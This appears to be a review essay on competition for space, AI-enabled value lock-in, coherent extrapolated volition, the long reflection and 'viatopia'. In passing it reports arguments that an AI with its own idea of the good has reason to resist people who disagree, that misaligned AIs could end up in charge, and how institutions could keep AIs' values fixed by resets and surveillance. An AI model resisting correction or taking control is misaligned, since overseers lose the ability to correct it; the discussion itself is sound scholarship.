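Competition could be fiercest in space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled settlers who hold varied values and choose their own strategies. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights against probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", most of which are lost on the way. Its success depends on a ratio:

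new colonies per colony = seeds launched / seeds needed for one to survive

Suppose that each colony at the frontier founds an average of two new colonies that survive. Some settlers could then launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier, and others could then overtake them in the same way. This would continue until each colony founded an average of only one that survived, when going any faster would mean dying out. A frontier colony might then turn everything it had into a million seeds, of which only one survived.

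Settlers who stopped to build a lasting civilisation would fall behind. If the descendants of frontier settlers kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry after the others even when left far behind. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Those trunks could be worth a lot to slower settlers with better values. In Hanson's model, a second wave at 79% of the first wave's speed could reach about half the volume, though he says he did not examine slower waves carefully. His result holds only if the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest strategy to take over and settlers do not coordinate. Hanson (2008) argues that the mix of personalities in space will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales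 they mostly compete.

Carlsmith thinks coordination could prevent much of the waste. If two groups each burn half their galaxies to keep up with each other, both would gain by agreeing to slow down. He worries more about "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wanted paperclips would have a reason to make a deal, because it would rather save its galaxies for paperclips. Saving resources would not appeal to a locust, which would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner.

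Those with good values might also be at a disadvantage if they refused to lie, had fragile humans to protect, or stopped to think while others launched spaceships. Carlsmith doubts that a universe of locusts would be completely worthless, because locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships, and any mind that can reflect on itself might be conscious. He is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure or care for the weak.

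### Why good values might keep up

Carl Shulman argues that good values would barely slow a spreading civilisation. A probe would already carry a huge store of navigation charts and engineering knowledge. Adding an instruction to create happy lives once the race is over might increase that store by a billionth and slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind a probe built only to spread as fast as possible, which is far less than the gaps chance would cause.

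Only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race ends before that tiny handicap adds up, as it eventually would in an endless universe. Error-correcting codes could also keep a probe's instructions from mutating the way genes do. The good civilisation would race as hard as its rival, burning resources where that gained more than it used up, and turn to creating good lives as the unclaimed galaxies ran out. If the two sides split the galaxies evenly and wasted little, the result could be half as good as if the rival had never existed.

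One objection is that the plan would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman answers that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The plan also depends on holding galaxies after claiming them. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the possible value. If attackers have the advantage, the good civilisation might have to devote most of its galaxies to weapons.

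Patience might even put altruists ahead. Selfish people usually want to enjoy their wealth within their own lifetimes, but altruists may care as much about people in a thousand years as about people now, and so save more. Suppose investments earn 5% a year, most people spend 3% of their wealth each year, and patient altruists spend 1%. The altruists' wealth then grows at 4% a year and everyone else's at 2%. If the altruists start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half after about 230 years. This is one reason Christiano expects patient people to gain influence over time.

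But selection for patience does not necessarily select for goodness. A selfish person who expected to live for a million years would also have reason to save, and so would an AI that wanted paperclips. Hanson's frontier settlers are extremely patient about any investment that keeps pace with the wave. Altruists also need secure property, and they have to finish saving before others claim the galaxies. The argument is therefore strongest if there is a long, peaceful period on Earth before the first launches.

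### Ending the race

Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level of decision-making, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a superintelligence. It could tax whatever gave harmful strategies their advantage and use the money to support lives worth living. Binding agreements between several powers could achieve some of the same results and leave power more widely spread. But the agreements would have to cover everyone able to launch a probe, because a single group outside them could restart the race.

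Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least from locusts, and he finds this frightening. An authority able to stop anyone from creating a locust could also stop dissent and experiment, or become incompetent without rivals. Agreements strong enough to work would need much the same powers of inspection and enforcement.

Even a successful authority would control only its own region. If it met alien locusts, it would have to join an arms race after all, and generations without competition might have left it badly prepared. Carlsmith suspects that life is too rare for this ever to happen.

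## Permanent decisions and proposals to postpone them

An authority strong enough to stop a race for the galaxies might also be able to make its own choices permanent. Rulers have tried this before and failed, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" collapsed after 12 years. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI, even if it were no more capable than a person, could let an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

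A feature of civilisation is called "locked in" once the range of its likely long-run outcomes has narrowed greatly. This can happen even if somebody still has the power to change course. For example, a ruler who could repeal a law but never will has locked it in. A society that settles on its values after centuries of open debate has also locked them in, so lock-in is not always bad.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects some events this century, such as the founding of institutions that AIs enforce, to have effects that last as long as those of human extinction. Some people doubt that anything done now, short of extinction, could still matter in the distant future, but he argues that even extinction may be less final than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably evolve to rebuild civilisation.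 If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our region. Overall, that leaves about a one-in-four chance that the region would stay empty, so preventing extinction would mostly change who used the galaxies.

### How a choice could last

Past regimes changed for several reasons, and Finnveden and colleagues think that technology could remove each of them.

| What changed past regimes | Example | What could remove it |
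|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire | A world government |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changing Soviet and Chinese communism | Medicine that stops ageing, or AIs in charge |
| New technology | Printing helping Protestantism to spread | Reaching technological maturity |
| Rebellion | Soldiers joining a coup | AI soldiers and police that never change sides |

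Ending ageing might matter less than it appears to in the table. Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age.

A permanent regime would need to preserve its aims exactly. Written documents do this badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. An AI that had learned in detail what the regime's founders wanted could answer new questions on their behalf, and computers can copy it almost without error. If each copy of a stored digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and the computer uses the majority value, the result is wrong about three times in 10,000 with three copies and less than once in a billion with eleven. A fire could ruin every copy in one building, so the regime would also keep copies far apart.

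Even a perfectly stored AI might not stay loyal, because it has to learn new things to do its job, and learning might change its values. For hard decisions, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The institution could also brief several copies in different ways, compare their verdicts, and regularly reset the AIs that did routine work. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could stop anyone from studying it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even incoherent values could survive this way if the institution prevented progress in philosophy.

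A dominant power could enforce a constitution by building every military and police AI to obey it and to stop anyone from building AIs that did not. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could inspect the other's AIs. Surveillance would be affordable. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, so having an AI watch one person around the clock for a year would have cost about $88,000. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so by 2032 the same surveillance might cost between $300 and $15,000. A regime might not need to watch everyone, as long as it could prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

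Rulers could also design subjects who sincerely supported them. Most future minds will probably be digital, and whoever makes them could choose their desires. MacAskill thinks this could freeze moral views even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works like this, people could end it unintentionally by giving every new mind the moral views of their own time. People who could edit their own minds might also make their beliefs unshakeable, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a religion or party.

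If settlers prove hard to dislodge, early claims on space could last even if nobody planned for them to. Owners might later sell or give away some star systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

A government would not need all this technology at the start. If it were secure for 10 years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty such steps would cover about 10 million years, but the government would have to survive every one, which depends on how quickly it can reduce the threats to it. With a constant 5% risk of losing power at each step, it would have only a 36% chance of getting through all 20. If the risk started at 10% and halved at each step, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

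### What could still undo it

These arguments assume that people can make AIs reliably pursue a chosen goal. Otherwise, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge, which would also be hard to reverse. They admit they cannot rule out every source of drift in an AI's values, and they worry that hackers could do more damage in a world with one centre of power.

A regime that lasted for billions of years might meet aliens at least as strong as itself. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects this in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever" is not at issue. Usable energy will also run out eventually, and physicists have studied the universe for only a few centuries, so they may have missed something that would end a regime sooner. But even within a billion years, a regime could determine the use of millions of galaxies, and Finnveden and colleagues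 count as lock-in anything that lasts for millions of years and greatly affects the value of the future.

Founders could also allow for deliberate change, for example by designing an institution that resists coups and invasions but can be changed by a vote. If all careful moral reasoning leads to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to reason could preserve very different values for long.

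Aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They don't claim that anyone is likely to build such a society, and say that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that its own founders couldn't change. MacAskill thinks somebody probably would, because rulers have often tried to destroy rival beliefs. In the thirteenth century, for instance, Pope Innocent III called a crusade to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect, and it killed about 200,000 people.

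### Asking what people would want

One way to avoid making today's values permanent is to have an AI work out what people would want if they were wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

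The AI would do something similar for all of humanity:

1. It models the mind of every living person.
2. It works out what each of them would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish to be, and had matured in contact with everyone else.
3. It measures how uncertain each result is ("spread"), how far it contradicts itself ("muddle"), and how hard it would be to explain to the person today ("distance").
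4. It acts where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.
5. It lets those wishes rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

If the results are too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

Under the fourth step, the AI might readily stop anyone from filling distant galaxies with suffering, but it would need very broad agreement before filling them with any particular kind of life. Yudkowsky began to doubt this step within days, worrying that demanding compromise from the start would make it too hard to adopt better rules later. He suggested basing the balance between "yes" and "no" on humanity's extrapolated wishes instead.

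The procedure might give no single answer, even for one person. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) asks whether someone who sets out to solve ethics should begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. Each would change how they understood the others, so the same person could reach different conclusions depending on the order. Another commenter doubts that people have settled values for unfamiliar situations, and thinks they make them up when they face those situations. If so, the AI would be choosing between several possible versions of Fred.

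People's wishes may also conflict. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, but he gives no formula for the weights. He also acknowledges that different reasonable starting versions of the procedure might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standards. He would accept this if every result were a nice place to live. But on a linear view, one nice place could be worth a thousand times as much as another, so the programmers' initial choices could matter enormously.

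Those choices include whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. Digital minds that did not yet exist would have no say in that decision.

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. The judge might prevent a disaster, but could also block moral progress. He points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A judge from today might similarly reject a future that was better than ours.

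### Thinking first and expanding later

Humanity could take the time to reach its own conclusions instead of relying on predictions of them. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) gives a definition from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. In a "long reflection", civilisation would spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. Toby Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Before starting, humanity would reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero.

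By Ord's figures, waiting 10,000 years would put only about two millionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach. The people living during the delay would bear the larger losses. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks why 500 generations should give up the benefits of new technology for descendants further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

Somebody would also have to stop people from launching probes before the reflection ended. If 100 groups could launch probes and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did within 10,000 years. Stocker thinks that preventing this would take authoritarian institutions. He adds that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and that people might enhance their own minds before the reflection began. These are among the choices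 that the reflection was supposed to examine, so humanity would have to make them before it had thought them through.

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, also expects a long reflection to need a world government. In passages reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices about technology and customs add up, within decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing these changes would take much more control than preventing nuclear war. He adds that people might grow used to a static world and come to think it ideal, and that a small group could prolong the reflection forever if ending it required a strong consensus.

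One commenter replies that a reflection could forbid only changes that nobody could ever undo and allow those that are hard to reverse. This would need much less policing but protect less, because a society can drift a long way through changes that it could reverse but never does. Another commenter accepts that the reflection might never end but prefers that risk to AI destroying humanity or competition reshaping human values.

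A reflection might also fail to find an answer. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some good ways of life exclude one another. Athens offered its citizens broad political participation, while Sparta trained them for war, and no amount of thinking would produce a city with all the virtues of both. People who learned this from a reflection might stop looking for one best use of every galaxy and divide the galaxies among several uses.

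Wei Dai worries that time alone won't be enough. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, overconfident, easy to manipulate and strongly motivated by status, and that AI help might not fix this. He wants a "Long Self-Correction" to repair these faults before anyone builds extremely powerful AI. Ord replied that he sees this as part of the long reflection. He hopes to continue the messy process by which philosophy, politics and religion have improved morality over thousands of years, and fears that a formal procedure could get stuck.

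They may still disagree about the order of events. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord wanted humanity to become safe first and reflect afterwards. Dai thinks humanity cannot be safe until it has mostly corrected itself, because a flawed civilisation might reflect badly or stop too soon, convinced that it had finished. If he is right, people would have to improve their judgement while still in danger.

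### Heading somewhere good without choosing where

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares people seeking one to lost hikers who climb to higher ground before they know where to go. Utopians instead aim for one ideal society, and he notes that most past utopias now look dreadful. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks would not work if superintelligence brought many huge problems at once.

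The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever their other aims. MacAskill looks for similar goods for whole societies, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. He would add conditions that help a society guide itself, including keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect, and letting better arguments win over time.

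MacAskill calls his list provisional, and some of its items conflict. Faster AI might bring wealth and knowledge sooner but raise the risk of catastrophe. He objects that protopianism does not settle whether to speed up or slow down, but the same objection applies to his list until somebody ranks its items. A viatopia must also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, so it would need to lock in some of its rules. Without knowing which futures are near-best, people could not be sure that they were on track for one. They could check only whether they had kept their options open and were still correcting mistakes.

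MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests starting with a small step. The country that leads in AI could pause development for a month, then decide whether it needed another. Or it could invite every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI, and the delegates could adopt a temporary one for a year while they kept negotiating. A month is much easier to agree on than a century, and people would make each later decision with more information and better AI advice.

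This uses the same mechanism as lock-in escape velocity for a better purpose, and commenters noticed the similarity. One warned that people who want fast progress would see a one-month pause as a slippery slope to an indefinite one. Another said that temporary constitutions of increasing length could themselves be a gradual lock-in. From outside, the proposal would look like gradual lock-in, but it would differ if people could still vote to end each arrangement when its term ran out.

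Most people may not want a viatopia. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) argues that people would have to agree to reflect before making large irreversible changes, and then act on their conclusions. He expects abundance to help, because most people are content once their main needs are met. He also hopes that AI companies will be allies, since several of their leaders signed principles in 2017 saying that AI should benefit everyone. But signing a general statement is easy, and Arel admits that competition may be pulling these companies away from the public good.

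### Practical steps

MacAskill has proposed several ways to keep options open, though he says they need more research. One is to give every major new law or institution an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson argued that constitutions should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. If AI squeezes centuries of change into a few years, a law could expire after the world has done a certain amount of computing, rather than on a set date. But whoever gained power under a temporary arrangement might be able to force its renewal.

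Governments could also agree now to restrict claims on space once some threshold is passed, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. They would give up almost nothing today by agreeing. Keeping the agreement would be harder, because the Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and a country that captured much of it first could outgrow every other without fighting. MacAskill expects large-scale settlement to begin only a few years after governments realise it is near, so negotiators who waited for the threshold might be too late.

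A third approach is to work on the character of AIs. MacAskill would like them to be unsure about morality and to want whatever is good, because an AI that thinks about ethics in a reasonable way could correct its mistakes, while one with slightly wrong values would probably protect those values. Such AIs could give people better advice and, if AIs took control, produce a better future. He doubts that companies will build them, since companies want predictable models that avoid controversy. The approach also conflicts with making AIs easy to correct, because an AI that acts on its own idea of the good has a reason to resist people who disagree. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that AIs built to help people flourish could become paternalistic, so they propose letting users and communities choose the aims and spreading oversight across many institutions.

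Slowing AI development would give more time for all of this, but a country that slows down may lose to one that does not. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful, because leaders who already hold power have little reason to gamble on an economy that doubles every six months. Rivals could also watch each other and respond to cheating, which makes cooperation easier than if each had to decide only once. The United States might offer China a guaranteed share of the benefits in return for being allowed to go first, since both could prefer a certain share to a gamble on everything. But a single leading project would make it easier for one group to seize power, so MacAskill would want several companies or a coalition of democracies to share control.

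In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2026) favors a pause over the other options. Dickens lists eight problems that would remain after AIs were aligned, including AI welfare, threats of torture, and moral error. Philosophers have made little progress on similar questions in 300 years, and Dickens doubts they will do much better in the next ten. Getting even one wrong could be catastrophic. If each problem had an independent 80% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all eight would be only about 17%.

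AIs might do the research faster, but Dickens expects them to become good at AI research before philosophy. Superintelligence would then arrive before the philosophical questions were answered. It would also be hard to grade an AI philosopher's best work. Experts can tell that Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether he was better than Hume.

One commenter replies that a superintelligence with good enough values would probably solve the remaining problems itself. Dickens answers that almost nobody is trying to build an AI that works out what is ethical and does it, since most alignment research aims at AI that does what people want. Another commenter thinks several of the eight problems are ordinary problems of government, and that campaigners and lawmakers could make progress on them without settling any philosophy. This is a fair point about unemployment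 or the misuse of AI, but less so about moral error.

Dickens is unsure whether a pause is achievable or would help. Most people care little about the welfare of AIs or wild animals, and an aligned superintelligence might treat both better than humans would. In that case, a pause would benefit those beings only if people spent some of the extra time learning to care about them.
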